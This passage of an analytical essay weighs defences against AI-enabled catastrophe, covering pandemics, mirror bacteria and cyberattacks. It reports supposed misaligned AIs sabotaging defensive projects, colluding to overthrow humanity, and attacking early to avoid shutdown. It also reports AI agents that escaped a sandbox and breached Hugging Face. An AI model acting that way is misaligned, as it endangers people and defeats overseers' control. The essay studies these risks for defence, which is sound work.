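Abram Demski, another commenter, objected that AI would be inventing all this defensive technology. If the best systems were all misaligned and working together, they could fail to produce whatever would stop them, or produce a poor version. Another commenter, Viliam, imagined an attacker designing filters that work against every virus except its own. Davidson suggested asking human experts and the AI for separate lists of the fifty best defensive projects. If the AI missed an obviously good idea, its developers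 would have reason to be suspicious. Kokotajlo doubted that enough people would agree on what the omission meant, and Davidson conceded that a company might not make the effort.

Having several rival systems may not help either. Lukas Finnveden argued that several misaligned superintelligences would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils if there were no aligned one. Davidson replied that any one of them could betray the others to people for a reward, and that people can use courts and contracts to make their promise of a reward credible. Finnveden doubted that people would offer enough.

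Demski's and Finnveden's cases include no aligned superintelligence, so they don't show that aligned protectors would fail. They do show why people might not trust the protectors they have. A loyal system that says its rival is sabotaging the filters may look just like a disloyal one making the same claim. *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (Byrnes, 2022) lists this lack of trust among the reasons good AGIs (artificial general intelligences) would often fail to stop bad ones. Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or more resilient societies would solve the problem. The alternatives he considers are extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, or relying on friendly AGIs that would not let people correct them.

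Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about superintelligence, thinks defensive AI may arrive late even if it is possible. In the same discussion he asked where he could find an AI that talks people out of the delusions chatbots have encouraged, and why nobody had built one in advance. His question is a problem for anyone who expects defence to keep up automatically. It is less of a problem for Buterin, who says that someone has to choose to build the defences and would also like AI progress to slow down to allow time to build them.

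### How much lead time the protectors have

One rough indicator of the protectors' lead time is how far open-weight models trail the frontier. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can run the models and train the guardrails away. A cult that can't get unrestricted access to the best closed model can wait for an open-weight one to catch up, which in recent years has taken between a few months and about a year, depending on the models and the tests. If a dangerous skill appeared first in a closed model, the protectors might therefore have had several months before it became available to almost anyone.

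That is enough time to repair a lot of software or to write new rules for companies that sell DNA, but not to fit out two billion buildings at anything like today's speed. Work on slow defences therefore has to start before the dangerous skill exists.

The figure is only a rough guide even now. Tests usually compare overall performance, but an attacker needs just enough skill for one weapon, so a model that trails on average might already be good enough. However, a cult that downloads a model still has to buy equipment and do the physical work, which gives the protectors extra time.

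The current lag between the strongest AI systems and the rest may be a poor guide to what happens with superintelligence. If AI systems did most AI research and made it ten times faster, a six-month lag would contain five years of progress at the old rate. That would greatly help protectors if they were ahead and be disastrous if they were behind. Developers might also stop publishing their strongest models, which would lengthen the lag, or a thief might copy one, which would immediately end it. If the most capable system is misaligned, the protectors have no lead time.

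A short lag is therefore bad if the danger is a cult and good if the danger is the leading AI. Buterin's essay concentrates on the leading AI. He thinks defence is unrealistic mainly when one actor gets very far ahead, so he wants AI to spread widely enough for others to keep up, and he considers hostility to open-source AI increasingly risky. Kokotajlo agreed about that, but a commenter, Yonathan Arbel, pointed out that people were already removing the safeguards from many open models. An open model that could help France resist Consensus-1 might also help a cult design its virus.

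Giving hospitals, governments and security companies access to new capabilities before anyone publishes the model might provide some of each benefit. Defenders in many places would have a lead over the cult without one company being in charge of everyone's defence. This depends on all of them keeping the model secure, which becomes harder as more of them get access.

Barten and Martin argue that a misaligned AI that expects its developers to shut it down or replace it may attack while it is still weaker than humanity, since a small chance of success is better than none. The protectors would then face a much weaker enemy than Consensus-1, but they would have had less time to build their defences.

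## Engineered pandemics and mirror bacteria

Time matters more to the defender in biology than almost anywhere else, because a contagious virus makes its own copies. An attacker needs a hundred bombs to bomb a hundred cities, but someone who releases a virus only has to cause the first few infections, because the victims' bodies produce the virus that infects others. Suppose each infected person infects 15 others about 12 days later, roughly as measles does among people without immunity. One case becomes 15, then 225, and by the ninth round, about fifteen weeks after the start, the number would exceed the world's population.

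In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, calls biology by far the area he worries about most. He argues that a pathogen spreads by itself, while defenders have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people, and most of the damage is done before they finish. He would therefore rely mainly on prevention, and expects little from defence after a release unless new technology changes the balance. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is less definite. It says better biosecurity can probably reduce the risk at least partly, through measures such as cutting indoor transmission and developing antiviral drugs that work on many viruses.

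The cost ratio k is very large if the defender has to protect everybody. If a cult spends $1 million on a virus and the equipment that would stop it costs $5 trillion worldwide, k is 5 million. If 8,000 groups each spent $1 million, the same equipment would stop them all, but k would still be 625. Biology is offence-dominant on almost any assumptions like these, so defenders must hope they can afford a large fixed cost and pay it early enough.

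A very deadly virus can also fall well short of causing extinction. To show that such lethality is possible, Nielsen cites a strain of myxoma virus that kills nearly every European rabbit it infects. Australia released a similar strain in 1950 to get rid of its rabbits, and at first more than 99 per cent of infected animals died. Within a few years milder strains had taken over, because a rabbit that lives longer spreads the virus for longer. The surviving rabbits also passed on their resistance, and Australia still has a great many rabbits. But an attacker could release a second virus, so humans might not fare as well.

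### How much today's AI helps a novice

Few of the people who could make a dangerous virus would want to. Amodei suggests that skill and malice may even be negatively correlated, since a trained virologist usually has a stable career and a lot to lose. He fears that AI will break this correlation by guiding an angry loner through the steps of making a virus.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of whether AI can help novices with laboratory work in biology. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They had to work out for themselves how to do five tasks that stand in for the stages of making a virus. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading AI models of the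 time, without the usual filters for dangerous requests.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group did better on some smaller measures. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of them succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. The difference in success rates just missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

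That range is wide because so few people finished anything difficult. Amodei writes that Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 suggested AI was perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The trial doesn't really refute him, because doubling is well inside the range, tripling is just outside it, and the tasks were different. It does show that in 2025 a chatbot could not turn most beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks.

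One explanation is that laboratory work depends on practical skill, which nobody learns from text. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that bad advice was also to blame. In the original coding, 56 people in the AI group were counted as completing a planning step that could be done entirely on a computer, and only 12 of them went on to succeed in the laboratory. But the participants' notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked, so the success rate for the practical part was as high as 41 per cent, not 21. (Those 29 may have been the more careful participants, so the others might have done worse even with a good plan.) Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

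AI already helps far more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. On a test of virology troubleshooting, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22 per cent, novices with AI 28 per cent, and recent models alone 55 to 61 per cent, so the novices apparently lowered the models' scores.

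Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer but much weaker trial, a small comparison in which novices planned a hypothetical project with help from either the company's own Beam model or a rival, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helps novices. The participants did no laboratory work, one of them was a significant outlier, and Reflection was assessing its own product. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

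People with some training may be more dangerous than beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, suggests that users with basic university-level biology may gain more from AI because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that inexperience is a poor safeguard, since the simplest ways to misuse biology need only foundational skills. Their argument seems right for the longer term, because a superintelligence would give good advice, and if it could also operate laboratory robots, the user's lack of skill would hardly matter.

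### Checking orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order can screen each order for dangerous sequences, which costs much less than responding to a release. But screening doesn't yet work well. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. When he wrote, the United States had no federal rule requiring screening.

Partial improvement would achieve little, because if 37 of the 38 companies screened perfectly, a cult could still buy from the last one. A law covering every supplier might take effect within a year or two, but it would have to apply in other countries too. Screening would also have to keep up with the attackers' software. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi et al., 2026) found that AI agents beat the median human expert on all three of its tasks, one of which tested whether screening can be evaded.

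An aligned superintelligence could probably judge what an unfamiliar genetic sequence would do, instead of just comparing it with a list. That would be a large improvement, but screening would still not help if somebody stole a live sample from a laboratory.

AI companies can also screen requests for advice. Amodei says Anthropic's filters for biological weapons account for close to 5 per cent of the running costs of some models, and he worries that competitors will leave such filters out to save money. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 specialised biological AI tools, which found that only 3 per cent had any safeguards.

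### Detection and vaccines

If nobody prevents the release, the defenders have to act faster than the virus spreads. If one case becomes 15 in 12 days, cases double about every three days. At that rate, it takes roughly 60 days to get from 10,000 cases to eight billion, and 30 days from 10 million. (Real spread would slow towards the end, as the virus ran out of people to infect.) Detecting the outbreak at 10,000 cases instead of 10 million therefore gives the defenders about one more month.

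Doctors might miss a virus that spreads before people feel ill, but laboratories can look for unfamiliar genetic material in sewage, including sewage from aircraft. If each site cost $1 million a year, a thousand sites would cost $1 billion, which is very little for protection against extinction. Many countries already test sewage for polio or Covid, so building a wider network would probably take a few years at most. The network would prevent infections only if people believed its warnings and acted on them.

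A vaccine would come too late to protect people on its own. Covid vaccines took most of a year to reach the public. The EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons* reports that CEPI, an international vaccine organisation, has since set a goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days. Even if CEPI meets that goal, the virus in the example will have reached almost everyone by day 60.

The vaccine may also be too weak. Suppose everyone in the world gets a very good vaccine that blocks 90 per cent of transmission. Each case then infects 1.5 others instead of 15, so the outbreak still grows. A modest second measure that halved the remaining transmission would lower this to 0.75 and end the outbreak.

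### Respirators, filters and lamps

A respirator is a mask that fits tightly enough to filter nearly all the air its wearer breathes. The American N95 standard requires the material to stop at least 95 per cent of test particles. Leaks around the face matter more than the material, and American workplace rules assume that a properly fitted half-face respirator cuts the particles its wearer inhales by a factor of ten. A reusable respirator costs about $30, so one for every person on Earth would cost about $240 billion, or about 0.2 per cent of a year's world output.

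Governments would have to buy respirators in advance, because any that still had to be made might take months to arrive, which is too long. People who already have a respirator can put it on in a minute.

People also take respirators off to eat and sleep, and few would wear one at home with their children. If half of all transmission happens at home, perfect respirators everywhere else would cut the total only by half. Respirators are more valuable for keeping essential services running. Equipping 500 million people who work in power, water, food and medicine would cost $15 billion and let them work during a pandemic that would otherwise keep them at home.

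Air filters protect everyone in a room without anyone having to wear anything. The best common type removes at least 99.97 per cent of the particles that are hardest to catch, but only from air that passes through it, so the benefit depends on how fast air moves through it. A portable filter for a single room costs roughly $100 to $200.

Far-UVC lamps emit short-wave ultraviolet light that damages germs but hardly penetrates living skin. According to the EA Crux Project, the light can inactivate at least 95 per cent of airborne pathogens. Infections wouldn't necessarily fall by as much, because people also infect each other at close range, before the light has had time to act. The lamps typically cost several hundred dollars each. They produce some ozone, and people have much less experience of living with them for decades than they have with filters.

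Most of the delay in deploying filters and lamps comes from manufacturing and installing them, so they should be in place before an attack. Vitalik Buterin's reply to *AI 2027* relies on people's buildings already having equipment like this when the attack comes.

### How many layers are enough

An outbreak shrinks if each case infects fewer than one other person on average. If each case would otherwise infect 15 others, transmission has to fall by more than 14/15, or 93.3 per cent. No single measure described so far is likely to achieve that across a whole society. But four measures that each halve transmission independently would together cut it by 15/16, or 93.75 per cent, which is just enough.

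Defenders against extinction don't actually have to get that far. In the simplest standard model of an epidemic, where everyone mixes evenly and the measures stay in place throughout, the share of people who never catch the disease is the solution s, below 1, of

s = e^(−R(1 − s))

where R is the number of people each case infects at the start. For a population of eight billion it gives these results.

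| Layers that each halve transmission | Each case infects | Cases double every | People who escape infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 3 days | about 2,400 |
| One | 7.5 | 4 days | about 4.4 million |
| Two | 3.75 | 6 days | about 210 million |
| Three | 1.9 | 13 days | about 1.9 billion |
| Four | 0.94 | cases fall | nearly everyone |

With no protection, the virus reaches almost everyone who mixes with other people, and the survivors are people with natural resistance or living on islands or in refuges. Two layers of protection still fail badly by ordinary standards, since billions of people fall ill, but about 210 million never do. The first one or two layers provide most of the protection against extinction.

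Layers also allow more time to develop a vaccine. With three in place, the virus takes about 260 days instead of 60 to spread from 10,000 cases to everyone, so a vaccine that arrives on day 100 can still save most people.

Four layers are barely enough to end the outbreak, however. If each case infects 0.94 others, an outbreak of 10,000 cases causes another 150,000 infections and takes nearly five years to die out. People would have to keep up every measure for that time. A fifth layer would cut the extra infections to about 9,000 and the time to about five months. Planning for more protection than the threshold requires would make sense.

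### Where independence fails

The calculation assumes that the four layers cover all transmission. Suppose a tenth of it happens in places that have none of them, such as crowded homes or prisons. Then each case still infects 15 × (0.1 + 0.9/16) = 2.3 others, and the outbreak grows. Four layers are enough only if the uncovered share of transmission is below about 0.4 per cent. Gaps larger than that are likely, because poor neighbourhoods and poor countries would probably get the measures last, and people who distrust the government may refuse them all.

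When two methods clean the same air, their removal rates also add up, but their reductions don't multiply. The amount of virus in a room is inversely proportional to the total rate of removal. If ventilation replaces the air twice an hour, adding a filter equivalent to two more changes an hour halves the virus. Adding a lamp equivalent to another two cuts it to a third of the original level, whereas two independent halvings would leave a quarter. Reaching a sixteenth by cleaning the air alone would take the equivalent of 32 changes an hour in total. The reduction from a respirator does multiply with the reduction from cleaning the air, because a respirator removes a share of whatever virus is left.

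A power failure would also disable filters and lamps at the same time. A superintelligent attacker would surely notice this and might combine a virus with a cyberattack on the electricity grid. This is a good reason to have some protections that work without electricity, such as respirators and open windows.

### Barriers and cures

A vaccine or drug usually works against one disease or a few related ones, so an attacker can choose a disease that has neither. This is the worry behind Sotos's million different attacks, each of which takes time to counter. A filter works about equally well against any airborne virus, including an engineered one, because it captures the particles that carry the virus between people.

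Barriers can also work before anyone knows about an attack. A cure helps only after someone has detected the disease, identified it and made enough doses, but a filter installed beforehand is already working when the first infected traveller arrives. Filters also prevent many colds in the meantime, which makes the expense easier to justify to people who don't believe in the threat.

Cures are still needed for people who are already infected, and for diseases that spread through insects, food or water, which air filters don't stop. If airborne spread were blocked, a capable attacker would presumably consider these other routes. It is harder to cause a fast pandemic through them in countries with clean water and good pest control, but many people live elsewhere.

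### What it would cost to protect every building

Carl Shulman, as reported by Nielsen, observes that a high-containment laboratory and ordinary property in San Francisco both cost very roughly $1,000 per square foot. This is encouraging, but the world has about 250 billion square metres (2.7 trillion square feet) of floor space. Building all of it to that standard would cost about $2,700 trillion, more than twenty years of world output.

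Nielsen calls the comparison slightly tongue-in-cheek and doesn't propose that people live in laboratories. The laboratories are also the wrong model in one respect, because they are mainly meant to keep germs in. San Francisco's prices include some of the most expensive land in the world, so the comparison tells us more about what rich people already pay for space than about what safe air would cost.

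Filters and lamps would be far cheaper than containment. At a guess of $20 per square metre, fitting them everywhere would cost $5 trillion, or 4 to 5 per cent of a year's world output. The world could pay for this in under three years if it spent the same share of its output on clean air as the United States loses to fires and spends on fire protection. Replacing filters and lamps would then cost perhaps another $1 trillion a year.

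So the world could afford it, but there's little sign that it will spend the money. Britain recently set up what Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes as the world's first AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. This funding is for research rather than filters, and it comes to less than a ten-thousandth of $5 trillion.

Protecting only enough people to avoid extinction would cost much less. A million people with 30 square metres each would need about 320 million square feet. Even at $1,000 per square foot, that comes to $320 billion, or roughly 0.3 per cent of annual world output, which a single rich country could pay. The people inside would still need food and somebody to maintain the machinery, as in any refuge.

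### Mirror bacteria

Most of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right glove. Life on Earth uses almost exclusively one form of each. Its proteins are made of left-handed building blocks, and its DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of every one of these molecules. No such organism exists, but chemists do make individual mirror molecules, which could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

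In December 2024 a group of prominent scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror organisms, which some of them had previously regarded as a long-term goal. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* summarises their paper and the accompanying 299-page technical report. The scientists estimated that creating mirror bacteria was at least a decade away and would take major advances and a lot of money.

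They feared that immune systems, which recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, would often fail to recognise a mirror bacterium. It could then multiply in the human body with little resistance, and it might do the same in animals and plants. Outside the body, most of the viruses that infect ordinary bacteria and the microbes that eat them would have trouble attacking a mirror cell. An escaped mirror bacterium might therefore persist in soil and water and spread like an invasive species.

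A mirror bacterium would have at least one serious disadvantage, since it could use fewer of the nutrients around it. The scientists thought that a sufficiently robust one might still survive and even thrive.

Others are less sure that a mirror bacterium would be good at causing disease. KZ24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни* (The danger of mirror life) reports that, according to British scientific advisers, reversed molecules may help the bacterium escape the immune system but could also hinder some of the ways in which bacteria infect cells. This doubt is reasonable, though some bacteria kill by multiplying in the blood and don't need to enter cells. KZ24.news also considers it an overstatement that such a bacterium would certainly destroy all life. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board nevertheless warned in 2026 that the consequences could be catastrophic in some scenarios.

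Experiments can't easily settle the matter, since a full test would require making the organism. In June 2026, Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall applied questions they had developed for risky virus research, including whether researchers can minimise the inherent risks, in the journal *mSphere*. Wain-Hobson's *More tedium to call out* quotes them as concluding that making mirror organisms fails the test, because even a remote possibility of escape matters if the result would be existential. Wain-Hobson thinks they have been far too lenient towards risky virus research, but he praises this conclusion for its clarity.

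The best defence against mirror bacteria at the moment is that nobody knows how to make them. In July 2026, the RAND Corporation published a strategy for stopping anyone in the world from creating mirror life. The Straits Times article calls for global rules and screening of DNA and RNA orders, with an exception for useful mirror molecules. Prevention looks unusually feasible because few laboratories could attempt the work, the field's leaders oppose it, and there is little money to be made from whole mirror organisms, as opposed to mirror molecules.

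Superintelligence could change that. Amodei thinks a system far more capable than today's might discover how to create mirror life much more quickly and help someone do it. If AI made research ten times faster, a decade of work would take a year. Aligned superintelligences could use the same period to prepare.

Detection of mirror bacteria is at a very early stage. In October 2026, Lewis MacKenzie, Dominic Black and Robert Pal proposed a method in *Royal Society Open Science*, as described in News Maven's *Would you know how to distinguish a “mirror” cell*. They would add fluorescent dyes to a sample and measure the circular polarisation of the light, which could differ between an ordinary cell and a mirror one. Nobody has tested this on a mirror cell because none has been made.

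Filters and respirators would keep some mirror bacteria out of people's lungs, but they wouldn't protect crops. The world's farmland covers about 16 trillion square metres, more than sixty times the floor space of all its buildings, so enclosing it all is impractical. People in clean buildings could still starve if the bacteria destroyed enough of the plants outside. Drugs might save patients and perhaps farm animals, but they couldn't clear the soil of bacteria already living in it.

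A mirror bacterium might also persist permanently. Bacteria that live in soil don't need human hosts, so people in a refuge couldn't wait for them to die out as they could with a virus. The refuge would have to produce its own food indefinitely.

Even that looks possible on a small scale. The world uses about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person, so 5,000 people would need around 10 square kilometres, or much less with intensive indoor farming. The Netherlands alone has roughly 100 square kilometres of greenhouses. Those greenhouses aren't sealed against bacteria, and workers and insects go in and out all day. But with a few years' lead time, an aligned superintelligence could probably build sealed ones and stock them with clean soil, seeds and animals before any release.

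## Attacks on software and automated infrastructure

Sealed greenhouses, air filters and sewage monitoring would all need electricity, and software would probably run most of them. Cyberattacks rarely kill anyone directly, but an attacker could use one to take over dangerous equipment or switch off equipment that keeps people alive.

### How a cyberattack could contribute to extinction

A misaligned AI system that lacked its own laboratory, unlike the cult in the virus case, could break into an automated one and have it make the virus. It might also take over chemical plants to make the heat-trapping gases in RAND's study, or turn drones and factory robots against people. These attacks work only if the equipment can do the job without human help. In most laboratories today, someone still has to carry samples from one machine to the next, and might notice something wrong. As robots do more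 of that work, hacking a laboratory becomes more useful to an attacker.

The protectors' own AI systems are probably the most valuable target. Four independent layers of defence might let through only one attack in 10,000. But if a single AI system runs all four, and the attacker has a 1 per cent chance of taking it over, about one attack in a hundred gets through. The attacker could make a small change so that the system misses one virus when it checks DNA orders, which would be much harder to notice than switching the system off. Running each layer on a different system, built by different people, would reduce this risk a good deal.

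Cutting off food and power could kill many people, but probably not everyone. About 700 million people have no electricity at home, and many of them grow some of their own food. Roughly half of humanity depends on synthetic fertiliser, so closing every fertiliser factory for years could starve billions and still leave billions alive. The damage can also often be repaired. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours by working the switches by hand. A fully automated grid might have no manual switches, or nobody who knew how to use them. If an attack wrecked large transformers, replacing them could take years.

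A blackout is more dangerous during a disease outbreak, because it would switch off the air filters and germ-killing lamps. If people were relying on those to keep the outbreak shrinking, the outbreak would start to grow again.

### Why defence might eventually win

Software repairs are easy to copy, and a program that nobody changes has a finite number of flaws, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, so defenders could in principle repair them all. But it is hard to know when they have found the last one. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10^38 possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10^22 years.

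*Formal verification* avoids this by proving mathematically that a program behaves as its specification requires for every possible input. The developers write the specification in a precise language, someone writes a proof, and a small separate program checks each step. People could therefore use proofs from an AI system they suspect is misaligned, as long as they trust the specification and the checker.

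The best-known example is seL4, a kernel (the core of an operating system, which controls what other programs can do with the machine). In 2009 its developers finished proving that about 8,700 lines of code met their specification. The proof took roughly 11 person-years, not counting work on general tools. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports that the Linux kernel has more than 40 million lines. At the same rate per line, proving it correct would take about 50,000 person-years. A superintelligence might do this quickly, although code that wasn't designed to be proven correct could be much harder to verify.

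A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, which may leave out something important. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that discards the list and outputs nothing meets it. Similarly, a DNA company might prove that its software ships only to registered customers, but the cult could still order DNA by registering.

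Proofs about software also usually assume that the hardware works. In 2018 researchers announced Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in most modern processors that could let attackers steal secrets even from correct programs.

Even verified software will carry out commands from an employee who has been bribed or tricked. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that attacks on badly prepared organisations often succeed through human failures rather than brilliant technical discoveries. They add that real software keeps changing and even a repair can introduce a new flaw. Developers would therefore have to extend the proof with every change.

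### Attack and defence in 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute tests AI systems on simulated networks, including one where a full attack takes 32 steps. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported the institute's finding that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to complete both of its simulations end to end. Earlier models had completed only parts of an attack. A real network with alert staff could be harder to attack than the simulations.

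In September OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models rated that high. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework roughly defined the rating as being for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Cyber Developed 948 Linux Exploits* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a variant of Astra for authorised security work, and let only selected customers use it.

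Real attacks seem to have increased too. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* (2026) cites Google figures showing that monthly disclosures of software flaws more than doubled between the start of the year and October. More disclosures could be good news, since they partly reflect better searching by defenders, but the number of flaws that attackers were exploiting rose similarly.

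In April, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations early access to Mythos Preview so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Within about a month, they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Outsiders don't know how many they have fixed, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco repair their own products quietly (Cornelißen 2026, *Glasswing*).

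The figures are better for open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scans this software itself and reports flaws to the maintainers. Openwall (2026), a security site, preserves the totals from May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November. In October, OpenAI similarly searched the Linux kernel for flaws that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine.

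| Who searched | Flaws found or reported | Known repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Glasswing partners, own software, first month | over 10,000 serious ones | no public total |
| Anthropic, open-source software, to 22 May | 1,596 | 97 |
| Anthropic, open-source software, to 2 November | 5,087 | 629 |
| OpenAI, Linux kernel, after ten days | 948 | 61 |
| Mozilla, Firefox 150 | 271 | 271 |

Between May and November, the share of flaws that Anthropic had reported with a known repair doubled from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number without a known repair tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,500.

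The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in June, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic had explained that developers customarily get 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw, so many repairs were still to come. That was a fair answer in May, but it's a poor one for November. Even if all 629 repairs were for flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of those flaws would still have had no known repair more than five months later. (Some were probably duplicates, or problems that the maintainers had decided not to fix.)

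VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher and counts only 217 repairs. Cornelißen explains that 217 is the number marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while 629 includes every flaw for which the maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they answered the report. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, so it isn't neutral, but its complaint about wasted effort has some merit. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's scanner did not describe vulnerabilities.

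AI models can now find possible software flaws faster than people can review them. In May, some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. By November, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them.

VulnCheck counts 1,654 duplicates in the ledger and suspects that other people are finding the same flaws while the reports are pending. If so, attackers with similar models will probably find many of them too, which makes a backlog of unrepaired flaws more dangerous. The same overlap helps defenders who repair what they find, because their repairs remove flaws that attackers would also have found.

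Organisations that control their own code do much better. Mozilla's repairs are one example. In another, customers of an Anthropic security tool patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Open-source software also shows signs of improvement. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* (2026), AI-written fixes now arrive faster than bug reports in one part of the Linux kernel. Torvalds, who created Linux, thinks most other parts haven't reached that point.

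OpenAI's search also gives a rough idea of the cost ratio, k. *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that the search cost $1.2 million, including draft patches for all 948 flaws, or about $1,300 per flaw. If an attacker could find one flaw at that price and the defender had to find and patch them all, k would be 948. Against 948 such attackers, k would be 1, because the same patches protect every machine that installs them. These figures exclude the cost of the human reviewers, who were the bottleneck.

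### Why available fixes go unused

A software fix protects a system only after someone installs it. Murphy and Stone use the term *trailing-edge organisations* for those that run old software, employ few security staff and install updates late. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

The WannaCry attack of 2017 hit hundreds of thousands of computers through a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. In March of the same year, the credit-reporting company Equifax learned of a serious flaw and updated most of its systems within days, but it missed one old application. Intruders got in through that application in May and stole records on about 148 million Americans before Equifax noticed 76 days later. Equifax had not kept a proper inventory of its software or automated its updates,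 although an audit had recommended both years earlier.

Neglect like this can be rational. If a company has a 1 per cent chance each year of an attack that would cost it $1 million, its expected loss is $10,000, and it won't spend $50,000 on better security. Murphy and Stone argue that most badly defended companies escaped attack because there were too few skilled attackers to target them all. AI removes that protection. If it makes attacks twenty times as likely, the expected loss rises to $200,000, and the spending becomes worthwhile. But Murphy and Stone expect many companies to act only after they have suffered serious damage.

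The company also counts only its own losses. A laboratory owner who makes the same calculation will leave out nearly all the harm a stolen virus could do to everyone else.

Attackers can also learn from repairs, because announcing a flaw in a program shows them where to look. AI shortens the time they need to exploit the flaw, so a two-week response, which may once have been prompt, could soon be far too slow.

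Some website owners can't fix a security flaw just by installing an update. In October 2026 developers released repairs for critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reports that the PHP Foundation had known about the underlying problem since 2024 but could find neither a way to exploit it nor a fix. Researchers using AI showed in August that it was exploitable, and the repair took about two months. PHP 8.1 and older versions will get no official fix, so owners of sites that use them have to move to a newer version first, which may break their sites.

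Late patching helps an attacker who wants to steal a dangerous capability much more than one who wants to shut down civilisation. If a thousand automated laboratories each have an independent 99 per cent chance of being up to date, the chance that all of them are is about 0.004 per cent, so an attacker who needs one vulnerable laboratory will almost certainly find it. An attacker who wants to stop a thousand equally well-patched power networks would find only about ten of them vulnerable.

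### How long it takes to learn who attacked

From 11 to 13 July 2026, an intruder attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on the 16th, and OpenAI concluded on the 20th that its own AI agents had probably been responsible. Fadilpašić (2026) reported this by the 22nd in *OpenAI says its models escaped a sandbox and breached Hugging Face*. Identifying the likely attacker took a week after the attack ended, even though OpenAI could search its own records and was willing to admit what it found. A hostile attacker would presumably be harder to identify.

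Murphy and Stone expect AI to make attackers harder to identify, at least at first. Investigators often recognise attackers by their habits, working hours and reused tools, but an AI system need not be consistent in any of these. Motive also becomes a weaker clue when small groups can attack targets that once only a state could reach.

Defenders can often block an attack without knowing who is behind it. But they have to identify the attacker to stop them from trying again or to deter others. A week might be quick for a criminal investigation, but a government whose power grid has just failed may feel it has only hours to decide whether a rival state was responsible. If it retaliates against the wrong state, the cyberattack could lead to a war that the attacker couldn't have fought itself.

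### What a superintelligent defender could change

The average number of unrepaired software flaws equals the rate at which new ones appear multiplied by the average time each stays open. If programmers introduce 1,000 flaws a year and each lasts six months, about 500 are open at any time. If each lasts a day, about three are open, and if each lasts an hour, there are usually none. A defender needs repairs to be that fast when an attacker can do enormous damage with a single flaw.

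A superintelligence could plausibly write and test a repair within an hour of finding a flaw. It could also check the reports that now wait for human reviewers and maintain old, abandoned programs. Better still, it could translate those programs into newer programming languages that largely prevent memory errors, which account for most of the flaws that Anthropic has published, and formally verify the parts that matter most.

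Very fast repair is also dangerous because it can spread a faulty or malicious update. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. An attacker who gained control of a system that updates every machine within the hour could do far more damage. Sensible protectors would release each repair to a few machines first, even though this leaves the rest exposed for longer.

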